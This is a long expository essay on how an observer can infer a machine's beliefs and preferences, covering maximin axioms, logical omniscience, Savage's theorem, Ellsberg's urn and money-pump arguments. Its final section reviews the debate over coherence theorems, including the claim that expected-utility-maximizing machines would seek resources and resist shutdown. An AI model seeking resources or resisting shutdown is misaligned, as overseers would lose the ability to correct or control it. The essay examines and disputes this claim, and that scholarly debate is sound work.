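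A further theorem shows that admissibility is "almost free". Suppose the agent satisfies the sure-thing principle (roughly, if it prefers an action in each of two cases, it also prefers that action when it doesn't know which case it is in). If an observer can attribute beliefs to the agent at the initial state and at every later revision state, then the observer can attribute admissible beliefs to it at every local state. The idea is that a plan that was best given the initial beliefs should stay best as evidence rules out some worlds.

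The argument needs care with maximin, which compares plans only by their worst case. If the trip to A is long anyway, a plan can waste a few metres on the way to B without making its worst outcome worse. Once the robot has seen the can at B, the rest of that plan is no longer the best available. The argument is safer for an agent that chooses well at every step. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe agents that plan by backwards induction, from the last decision to the first, in this way.

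Brafman and Tennenholtz regard the theorem as support for modelling belief change this way, and it does show that the assumption rules out little. Because it excludes so little, a successful admissible model is poor evidence that the machine's beliefs change by this rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz also point out that an observer can model some agents as if their beliefs were admissible even when those beliefs are not.

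### The axioms behind maximin

Their second question was when a machine's behaviour allows such a description at all. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, answer it for maximin with a representation theorem modelled on Savage's. The input is a ranking of the available actions for every set of worlds the agent might consider possible. An observer can describe the agent as using maximin, with some utility for each action in each world, if and only if the rankings satisfy two axioms:

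1. Closure under unions: if the agent prefers action a to action b when the possible worlds are V, and also when they are W, then it prefers a to b when they are V ∪ W.
2. A form of transitivity. Suppose b is better than a in world s, a is better than b in world t, and the agent picks b when it knows only that the world is s or t. Then it must consider a in s worse than b in t. Write this as (s, a) < (t, b), and write it also when s and t are the same world and the agent prefers b there. If a chain of such comparisons leads from one pair to another, and the agent's choices also compare the two ends directly, the direct comparison must agree with the chain.

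They illustrate the second axiom with someone choosing a sport. If jogging in warm weather is worse than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain is worse than walking in snow, then jogging in warm weather should be worse than walking in snow. So if this person prefers walking to jogging when it is warm, and jogging to walking when it snows, the person should walk when they don't know whether it will be warm or snowy.

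The first axiom is more questionable. It seems fine for a robot that brings coffee when the weather could be cold or warm, and also when it could be warm or hot, since the robot should then bring coffee when the weather could be any of the three. But Alex, another of their examples, likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is Swiss or American, and also if he knows it is Swiss or French. By the axiom, he must also eat it if it could be from any of the three countries. But if he considers the countries equally likely, the chance that the bar is Swiss has fallen from a half to a third, and he might reasonably refuse because of this change in probability, which maximin ignores.

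Maximin can also seem absurdly cautious. Suppose one action yields 1 in each of 100 possible worlds, while another yields 1,000 in 99 of them and nothing in the last. Maximin selects the first. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, reply that this is counterintuitive only if the numbers are sums of money. If they are utilities that an observer has attributed to a maximin agent on the basis of its choices, they only reflect the agent's preference for the first action. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to infer beliefs. In the robot example, the observer fixed the utility function in advance, at 30 minus the length of the path, and can't adjust it to fit the robot's choices.

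The same paper shows how much the inferred beliefs depend on the decision rule assumed. The table below gives the utilities of four actions in two worlds. Minmax regret minimises the largest shortfall from the best action in each world, competitive ratio does the same with ratios instead of differences, and maximax maximises the best-case utility.

| Action | Utility in world 1 | Utility in world 2 | Criterion that selects it |
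|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 60 | 10 | Minmax regret |
| a2 | 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| a3 | 30 | 21 | Maximin |
| a4 | 70 | 1 | Maximax |

With these utilities, the four criteria recommend four different actions. But if the observer can choose the utilities, any behaviour that fits maximin also fits minmax regret and competitive ratio. The two axioms characterise all three, so the observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of the three an agent uses.

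The agent's behaviour also cannot show that it has beliefs that go beyond its knowledge. Brafman and Tennenholtz report that if an observer can explain a behaviour by maximin over the plausible worlds, the observer can also explain it by maximin over all the possible worlds, with different utilities. Attributing beliefs lets the observer explain more behaviour only when the utility function is fixed.

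In that case, they give exact conditions for when suitable beliefs exist. An important clue is a choice that would be too risky if the agent took every possible world seriously. For instance, the hospital robot from the first section risks a 12-minute trip if it takes the short corridor, while the long one always takes 5 minutes. A maximin robot that considered a blockage plausible would never take the short corridor, so one that does take it must be treating a clear corridor as more plausible than a blocked one. The first condition is that these plausibility comparisons never form a cycle.

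### Logical omniscience

The model uses sets of worlds to describe knowledge and belief, so it implies that the robot knows all the consequences of what it knows. If a fact holds in every world the robot can't rule out, everything that follows from that fact holds in those worlds too. Logicians call this well-known defect logical omniscience. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka identified it in 1962, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes it as a question of how to balance idealisation against the logical abilities of the agents a system represents.

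The defect can make the robot's behaviour impossible to explain. Suppose the robot reads a truthful note: "The can is at A if 8,051 is a prime number, and otherwise at B." Since 8,051 is 83 × 97, the can is at B in every possible world that contains the note, so by definition the robot now knows the can is at B. But if it hasn't worked out the answer, it may sensibly head between A and B. The obvious explanation is that it believes {A, B}, but the model rules this out because no world with the can at A remains in PW(l).

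This may not matter much for knowledge. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) call their version of the definition "external". A designer uses it to reason about a system, and the system can't answer questions from what it knows in this sense. A designer can say that the robot's local state contains enough information to locate the can without claiming that the robot can use that information. But the point of attributing beliefs was to predict what the robot will do, and for that purpose it matters whether the robot has done the arithmetic.

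One response separates implicit from explicit knowledge. In the logic of awareness, which Fagin and Halpern developed in the 1980s, an agent explicitly knows a fact only if it both implicitly knows the fact and is aware of it. The robot then need not explicitly know every theorem. But *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that an agent in this logic explicitly knows q if it is aware of q and implicitly knows both p and that p implies q. If awareness just means having a proposition in mind, the robot explicitly knows that the can is at B as soon as it considers the possibility.

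Kurt Konolige's deduction model represents beliefs with sentences instead of sets of possible worlds. A believer has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes whatever those rules can derive from the base. A robot with no rule for division would never conclude that 8,051 is composite. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) compare this with their own computational model of belief. In both models, the observer has to supply the believer's reasoning mechanism as a parameter. Under suitable conditions, the observer can then find out what another agent believes by running that agent's mechanism on the observer's own machine. Konolige's believer still believes everything its rules can derive, however long the derivation, so a robot that can divide believes at once that 8,051 is composite.

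*Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago, 2006) argues against Dennett's method of assuming perfect rationality and then revising it downward. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information needed to find a winning line, so Dennett's method predicts that he will play it. If he misses it because he is short of time, that isn't a random slip, since he can explain afterwards that he would have found it with more time. The method also predicts that every student who knows the rules taught in a first-year logic course will get full marks in the exam. Jago's principle is that observers shouldn't attribute to an agent beliefs it couldn't assent to, given its cognitive limits.

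Jago therefore has the observer start with a minimal set of beliefs, the simple sentences that the agent's observations support, and draw a tree with that set at the root. Each branch adds one sentence that the agent could infer in a single step. The observer then finds the smallest depth, δ, at which the tree contains the beliefs needed to explain the agent's behaviour, and attributes to the agent every sentence it could reach in δ steps. In Jago's notation, Bel φ means ◇^δ φ, where each ◇ stands for one possible inference.

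If the robot tests one prime number per step, it needs 23 divisions to reach 83. With a δ of 10 it doesn't yet believe that the can is at B, so heading between A and B makes sense. The observer can then check whether the same δ predicts how the robot responds to notes with easier or harder numbers. The number of steps depends on which inference rules the observer assumes. Jago points out that many people find it easier to reason from "if p then q" and p to q than from "if p then q" and not-q to not-p. His model can reproduce this by including only a rule for the first inference, so that the second takes several steps. When the observer knows a rule-based program's actual rules, Jago uses those, but the observer can't learn a robot's rules just from its path across a room.

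Another difficulty is that a robot with time for only one of two calculations would count as believing the results of both, since each is within reach on some branch. A single δ also can't describe an agent that reasons deeply about one subject and barely at all about another, such as a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem. Jago proposes restricting the tree to inferences relevant to the behaviour in question. The observer then has to judge which inferences are relevant, as well as which rules the agent uses and how far it has followed them.

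## Inferring probabilities from bets

Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer had to know what the robot wanted before working out what it believed. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to infer both from choices alone. Suppose a program chooses among bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, and an observer can offer it any bet but can't read its code.

The simplest approach is to read credences off prices. If the program will give up at most $18 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains, perhaps its credence in rain is 0.18. But this is correct only if the program's utility rises in proportion to money, which the observer has no right to assume. Ramsey's method measures utilities first:

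1. Find a proposition in which the program has a credence of 0.5. It should be "ethically neutral", meaning that the program doesn't care in itself whether it is true. A coin landing heads will do. Suppose the program prefers $100 to nothing, but is indifferent between winning $100 on heads and winning $100 on tails. If P is its credence in heads, then P u($100) + (1−P) u($0) = P u($0) + (1−P) u($100), so P is 0.5.
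2. Use the coin to measure utility. Set u($0) at 0 and u($100) at 1. If the program is indifferent between $40 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, u($40) is 0.5. If it is also indifferent between $18 and a coin toss for $40 or nothing, u($18) is 0.25.
3. Use the utilities to measure its credence in rain. If the program is indifferent between $18 and the bet that pays $100 if it rains, that credence is (u($18) − u($0)) / (u($100) − u($0)) = 0.25.

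In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) calls the ratio in the third step the betting formula. It works only if the program's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Ramsey's definition assumes this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out.

Offering a bet can also disturb what the observer is trying to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that an agent's credence in a proposition can differ from its credence that the proposition would be true if the agent bet on it. For instance, the program may be almost certain that it will place no bets today, but it would lose a bet on that proposition because placing the bet would make it false.

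### Savage's theorem

Savage's 1954 theorem puts the same idea on a full set of axioms. A state is a complete description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and an event is a set of states. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so a $100 bet on rain is the act that gives $100 in every rainy state and $0 in the others. In plain words, the axioms are:

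1. Ordering. The program can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcomes in some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. Suppose two bets both pay $20 in dry weather and differ only if it rains or snows. If the program prefers the first, it still does when both pay nothing in dry weather. (Allais's lotteries are a counterexample to this axiom too.)
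3. Stable tastes. If the program prefers $10 to $5, it also prefers receiving $10 to receiving $5 if it rains, with everything else equal. The exception is a null event, one in which the program doesn't care what it gets, as when it is certain that the event won't happen.
4. Irrelevance of the prize. If the program would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is $100, it would also rather do so when the prize is $5.
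5. Some preference. The program strictly prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. Small events. If the program prefers one act to another, someone can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's outcome in just one of them wouldn't reverse the preference. Even a million-dollar prize makes no difference if it depends on a long enough run of heads.
7. Dominance. If the program prefers an act to every outcome that a second act could give, it doesn't prefer the second act. Lecture notes from MIT call this axiom "unavoidable but without essential meaning", and it matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes.

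The fourth axiom lets an observer compare credences without measuring utilities. A $100 bet on rain and a $100 bet on snow pay the same if won and the same if lost, so if the program prefers the bet on rain, it must consider rain more probable.

To turn this ranking into numbers, the observer can toss a coin ten times, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the program is indifferent between equal bets on any two of them, so its credence in each is 1/1,024. If it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any 255 sequences, but prefers a bet on any 257 to a bet on rain, then its credence in rain is between 0.249 and 0.251. More tosses would narrow the range.

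With finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies the first six axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their expected utility under some probability function and some utility function. *Savage's subjective expected utility model* states that the probability function is unique and that the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The probability function is also non-atomic, which means that any event with positive probability can be divided into less probable events.

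All this takes far more preferences than anyone could observe. Ten coin tosses and two kinds of weather already make 2,048 states. With only two possible prizes, there are 2^2048 different acts, a number with 617 digits, and the sixth axiom requires infinitely many states. An observer with a few hundred choices can usually establish only a range of credences. (Economists have other tests for finite data, which a later section describes.)

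In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reduced the number of states required by letting acts pay out in lottery tickets with known odds. If the program is indifferent between a $100 bet on rain and a ticket with a 25% chance of $100, its credence in rain is 0.25. This method needs only two states, but the program has to accept the ticket's stated odds.

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker removed the division into states, acts and outcomes. In their theory, an agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I bet on rain and it stays dry", and the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids artificial acts that nobody could perform. However, the ranking no longer determines a unique set of probabilities unless values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Suppose the program has a credence of 0.5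 in rain and values rain at −1 and dry weather at 1. A credence of 0.3, with values of about −1.67 and 0.71, can produce the same ranking of every proposition.

### When money is worth more in the rain

Savage's uniqueness result also depends on an assumption that his axioms don't express, which is that a prize is worth the same whichever state of the world occurs. Suppose the program bets on behalf of an ice-cream stall, and is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 if it stays dry. If it values money equally in both cases, its credence in rain is 0.5. But the stall earns little on wet days and may need the winnings more then, so the program's credence in rain could be only 0.2, with money worth four times as much to it when it rains.

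No choice among bets can distinguish these explanations. Take a bet whose prize would ordinarily have utility x if it rains and y if it stays dry. On the first explanation, its expected utility is 0.5x + 0.5y. On the second, the credences are 0.2 and 0.8 and the utilities are 2.5x and 0.625y, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 2.5x + 0.8 × 0.625y, which is also 0.5x + 0.5y. The same method works for any credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1, because the utilities can be rescaled to offset the change in credences. Economists call utility that varies with the state of the world in this way state-dependent utility.

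A defender of Savage can reply that outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, not just money, so "$100 on a wet day with no customers" and "$100 on a dry day with a queue" are two outcomes, each with its own utility. But Savage's theorem also requires constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. The constant act for the first outcome would have to produce a wet day with no customers even in a state where the weather is dry and the stall has a queue. Nobody can offer the program that bet, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the program to prefer it.

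If outcomes are sums of money, constant acts are easy to provide, since someone can pay the stall $100 whatever the weather. But the same sum can have a different utility in different weather. The third axiom excludes some kinds of state-dependence, such as preferring an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun. It allows a program to value every sum four times as much in the rain, because the program still ranks the sums in the same order in rain and sun.

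Savage's theory treats an act that has the same outcome in every state as also having the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that this assumption is "devoid of behavioral content". Savage's probability function is unique only if the assumption is made. Without it, infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences, and the claim that Savage's is the one the agent actually has is untestable. The conclusion seems right if the only evidence is choices among bets.

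Economists have tried to restore uniqueness without that condition. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms that allow utility to depend on events and offer an economic reason for selecting one of the many probability functions that fit. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two other systems. The first, by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind, may not yield a unique probability because it starts from an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily. The second, by Karni and Schmeidler alone, guarantees a unique probability. An observer could also look at the ice-cream stall's accounts to see how much it needs money on wet days, but that is evidence about the program's purpose, not its bets.

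### Different numbers for the same preferences

The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit credences that break the probability axioms, if the observer changes the rule for combining them with utilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through his example and four others. For a program whose credence in rain is 0.25 on the standard description, versions of all five look like this:

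| Description | Rain | No rain | Rule for valuing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.75 | Multiply each utility by its credence, then add |
| Rescaled | 2.5 | 7.5 | The same |
| Zynda's | 3.25 | 7.75 | Subtract 1 from each credence, multiply by the utility, then add |
| Exponential | 1.78 | 5.62 | Raise each credence to the power of its utility, then multiply |
| Risk-averse | 0.5 | 0.87 | Square the credence in winning the better prize, and use that as its weight |
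| State-dependent | 0.5 | 0.5 | The standard rule, with utilities halved in rain and multiplied by 1.5 otherwise |

On Zynda's description, certainty is a degree of belief of 10 and impossibility is 1. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is worth (3.25 − 1) × 1 = 2.25, and $18 for certain is worth (10 − 1) × 0.25, which is also 2.25. The program is therefore indifferent between them, as it was on Ramsey's method.

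Whether the six descriptions disagree about the program depends on what credences are. A constructivist thinks that probabilities only summarise patterns in preferences, and so will treat all six as equivalent. A realist thinks that credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, and so has to decide which descriptions disagree. *Realism and Representations* defends structural realism. On this view, the first four descriptions express the same credences in different ways, much as watts and decibels can both express the power of a sound, but the last two describe different psychologies.

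On this view, Zynda's example is less troubling than the one about risk aversion, because writing 0.25 instead of 3.25 only changes the scale. But a program that gives rain a low credence and is neutral about risk differs from one that is more confident of rain and risk-averse, even though the two accept exactly the same bets.

### Defining credence by preference

One response is to define an agent's credences as whatever numbers Savage's theorem assigns to the agent. Meacham and Weisberg challenge this proposal with the dilemma that the link between those numbers and degrees of belief is either an empirical claim or a definition.

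If the theorem is meant to describe people's actual beliefs, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. A weaker claim is that the theorem approximates people's beliefs, but rival theories, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict human choices better. An even weaker claim is that the theorem's numbers would describe people's credences if people satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has any evidence about such people, who might satisfy the axioms without having numerical credences.

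If the link between bets and credences is a definition, evidence can't refute it. But a definition that gives no credences to people who violate the axioms is a poor replacement for the ordinary notion of credence, which applies to them too.

The evidence about shoppers doesn't apply to a betting program, which may satisfy the axioms because someone wrote it to maximise expected utility. The worry about agents without numerical credences remains, because the program might be just a table of canned responses.

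Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected to the proposal in 2007 with the example of a Zen monk. The monk believes that Mount Everest stands across a valley from him and that K2 doesn't, but he is indifferent among all things and so has no reason to bet either way. He violates Savage's fifth axiom, so the theorem assigns him no credences. If such a monk is conceptually possible, credences can't just be preferences. A forecasting program that outputs a chance of rain but never chooses anything raises a similar problem.

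Some people reply that even the monk, who is supposed to be indifferent to everything, would rather avoid a kick in the shins. Elliott doesn't rely on this reply, because critics can raise the same worry without assuming total indifference. He accepts that the example refutes any view that reduces credences to the agent's preferences at a given time, but doubts that many people have held such a view.

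Functionalists have a better answer, which is to identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects. On David Lewis's version, a state can count as a belief because of what it typically does in a kind of creature, even if it doesn't do that in a particular individual. The monk's state leads people with ordinary desires to bet on Everest, so he has the belief even though he lacks the desires that would make him act on it.

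The philosopher David Christensen objected that beliefs are also closely connected to emotions such as fear and anger, so there is no reason to single out preference. Elliott replied that preference has a special role in explaining why beliefs come in measurable strengths. If someone's credence in rain is 2/3, the utility of a bet on rain is two thirds of the way from the utility of losing to the utility of winning. Nearly every rival to expected utility theory keeps this relation or something close to it, which also partly answers Meacham and Weisberg's evidence from psychology.

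Elliott defends a more modest and more plausible view than the one Meacham and Weisberg attack. But a functionalist also needs to know which internal state produces the accepted bets and what that state typically does, which a list of the bets doesn't show.

### The Ellsberg urn

So far the difficulty has been that too many descriptions fit. Sometimes no single probability function does. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes the first two of these bets on the colour of one ball, and the other two add a prize for yellow:

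| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference means that they consider red more probable than black. The second means that they consider "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore black more probable than red, which contradicts the first. These choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in what both bets pay on yellow.

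The example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961), he concluded that an observer can't infer probabilities from such choices "even approximately or qualitatively". Yet he found the behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it. People who choose this way are avoiding bets whose odds they don't know. A program could likewise prefer bets on rainfall in a town with a century of records to bets on rainfall in a town with none.

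We can attribute to these people a set of probability functions instead of just one. Every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. A cautious agent values each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If utility is proportional to money, bet I is worth $33 and bet II nothing, while bet III is worth $33 and bet IV $67. The agent therefore makes the usual choices, I over II and IV over III. The set also represents these people as having a definite credence in red but not in black, which is sensible for someone who knows only what the experimenter has told them.

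An agent's bets may not identify a unique set of probabilities either, because a wider range with less caution can explain the same bets as a narrower range with more caution. Suppose one agent's probabilities for black cover the full range from 0 to 2/3, and it values a bet by giving a weight of 3/4 to the worst expected utility and 1/4 to the best. A second agent's probabilities for black range from 1/6 to 1/2, and it considers only the worst expected utility. Both value a $100 bet on black at about $17 and a $100 bet on "red or yellow" at $50, and they agree about every other bet on this urn.

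## Whether inconsistent or incomplete preferences can be exploited

People who avoid the bets with unknown odds in Ellsberg's example violate an axiom of rational choice, but they do so deliberately and consistently, and it isn't obvious what they are doing wrong. A traditional reply to anyone who rejects an axiom is that someone could exploit their preferences to take their money.

Consider a program that trades bonds for a client. When two bonds' yields differ by less than half a percentage point, it prefers the safer bond. Otherwise it prefers the one with the higher yield. Bond A yields 4.0% and is the safest of three, B yields 4.4%, and C yields 4.8% and is the riskiest. The program therefore prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. It will pay $1 to swap a bond for one it prefers.

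Suppose an agent prefers bond A to bond B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a bond for one it prefers. If it starts with A, a dealer can sell it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent now has the same bond and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments to defend all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as requirements of rationality, although he admits that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump.

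### Traders that look ahead

The program loses money because it judges each swap as if it were the last. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and that the dealer leaves as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A, and it would rather keep C. It therefore pays $1 to swap A for C, because it prefers that to keeping A, and refuses the second offer.

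Gustafsson repairs the pump by rearranging the offers. The program again starts with A, and the dealer announces three offers, with the dealing to end as soon as the program accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The program would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it is therefore in effect choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is choosing between B and A minus $1, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. A longer series of offers with the same structure could cost it more than $1 million.

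Putting the payment first also answers the objection that backward reasoning often requires a trader to trust its later judgement even after it has made a mistake. Here the dealing stops as soon as the program pays, so the argument only has to assume that the program trusts its later judgement as long as it has chosen rationally so far.

The argument still makes several assumptions:

- The program knows all the offers in advance. Losing money to a better-informed dealer need not be a sign of irrationality.
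- Its preferences stay the same throughout, and it will pay at least a small amount for anything it strictly prefers.
- What it should choose now depends only on what it can still get. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some possible situation would force a trader to do this, its preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely that one is.

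The last assumption makes sense if the question is what rationality requires. It is much less helpful for predicting what a machine will be like, because a program that never meets such a dealer loses nothing by having cyclic preferences.

Another way out is to redescribe the options. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefer mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options, because staying would then be cowardly. This isn't a real cycle if staying at home and staying at home as a coward are different outcomes. Likewise, the bond program might treat "A less $1, when A was free" as a separate outcome that it ranks low. But Gustafsson accepts such distinctions only when it is rational to care about them. He thinks it is rational to care about cowardice, but not about a past opportunity.

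Transitivity covers indifference as well as strict preference. A trader that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers C to A, violates the axiom without having a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson extends one version of his argument to this trader by assuming that taking $1 away from one of two equally good options makes it the worse one. He also has to assume completeness, which is harder to defend.

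### Options the trader can't rank

Suppose B is now a stake in the client's family firm, and the program has no rule for comparing it with a bond. It ranks A above A-minus, the same bond less $1, but can't rank B against either. This is a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because a small change to one option doesn't create a preference. If the program were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A-minus. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, yet orthodox decision theory offers no advice for people who have them.

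The program may swap A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then swap B for A-minus, since it doesn't prefer B. It has then lost $1. But nothing forces it to make the second swap, so it might keep B. Gustafsson also argues that a careful trader would refuse the first swap, because it could lead to A-minus but not to anything the trader prefers to A.

He then uses this caution to build a pump that does force the loss. The program starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

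1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

The program might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with B less $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to B, so a cautious program would take B. At the second offer, it might pay the $2 or refuse and then take B at the third. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to A less $1, so it pays $1 immediately.

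Thornley blocks such pumps with a rule that the program never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the two-swap case, a program that has given up A for B will refuse A-minus. In the four-offer case, it won't accept the fourth offer after refusing B at the third, and it won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1. It can therefore safely refuse the first two offers, and it ends up with A or B at no cost.

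If the program's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. It would have no reason to go on to a later offer if everything it could get there were worse than something it was giving up. So if it does go on, the rule allows at least one of the remaining options, and by transitivity none of the forbidden options can be better than that one.

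### What the rule costs

The program has to remember which options it has turned down. Suppose two copies of it both hold B and are both offered A-minus. The copy that once gave up A must refuse, while the copy that started with B may accept. Gustafsson would object that this violates separability, since the lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost. That is a reasonable objection to the rule as an account of rationality, but Thornley's claim is about how advanced machines will behave, and an engineer can still give the program a list of the options it has turned down.

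Surprises can also make the rule impossible to follow. If the program gives up A for B and the dealer then unexpectedly cancels B, leaving a choice between A minus $1 and A minus $2, the rule forbids both. The rule needs an exception for such cases.

A program that avoids losses can still miss a certain gain. If it holds A and could swap A for B and then B for A plus $1, it shouldn't just keep A. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule for choosing among the plans the program can still carry out. The program discards any plan it ranks below another, then picks any remaining plan that isn't strictly worse than one available earlier. Petersen proves that a program that plans ahead with this rule avoids both sure losses and missed certain gains, even when chance events affect the outcome.

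Incomplete preferences also make gambles hard to compare. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains A and which contains B, and someone adds $1 to the first. The first envelope gives even chances of A plus $1 or B plus $1, and the second gives even chances of A or B, so the first seems better. But however the coin lands, the program must compare a bond with a stake in the firm, and $1 won't settle that. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that the program should still prefer the first envelope, because it offers better prizes at the same odds.

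Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, finds a more serious conflict. A trader that prefers one lottery to another should, it seems, prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman shows that this principle is incompatible with independence when preferences are incomplete and the set of options is rich enough. Giving up completeness may therefore require giving up either independence or this principle too.

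### The dispute over coherence theorems

These details became important in writing on AI because of an argument that capable machines will come to look like expected-utility maximizers. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected utility theory from just the need to avoid vulnerabilities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky points out that someone with circular preferences about where to be will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. He calls this one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems".

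The argument has two premises. The first is that, by these theorems, any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced machines won't follow dominated strategies. People who make the argument often add that machines that act as expected-utility maximizers would seek resources and resist shutdown.

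Thornley went through the theorems that these authors cite and found that none of them establishes the first premise:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected utility | It doesn't mention exploitation |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents with certain credences will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They don't constrain preferences |
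| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It mentions neither preferences nor exploitation |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Omohundro's derivation, Thornley adds, overlooks completeness altogether.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a short theorem. If an agent will pay some definite amount to move from any world to any other, and no circular series of moves makes it pay, then its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker result than maximizing expected utility. The commenter thought Thornley was reading other people's informal summaries too strictly, since a plain-English summary always leaves out some of a theorem's assumptions. By the end they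 agreed about the mathematics but not about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. Leaving out completeness does seem serious to methodical readers of the argument, because it is the assumption most open to doubt.

Thornley also says that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness. This is true of the full axioms, but the money pumps against cycles of strict preference don't require completeness, and neither does Gustafsson's money pump against the Allais choices. A trader with incomplete preferences can therefore still be exploited through some of the preferences it does have.

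Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than inevitability, that these arguments imply a pressure towards having goals. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, describe one way such a pressure could work. They imagine John and David sharing a pizza, which they will exchange for another only if both agree. Their utilities for three toppings are:

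| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David, as a pair, prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They could do better by signing a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. With well-chosen probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, but some of the mushroom outcomes become pepperoni. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni raises each one's expected utility by 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

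They acknowledge that their two diners think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that the contract might fail if the diners had different beliefs about future offers. Petersen's rule takes advantage of the first weakness. A trader that foresees both swaps can make them, since neither takes it to something it likes less, and it gets from mushroom to pepperoni without completing its preferences.

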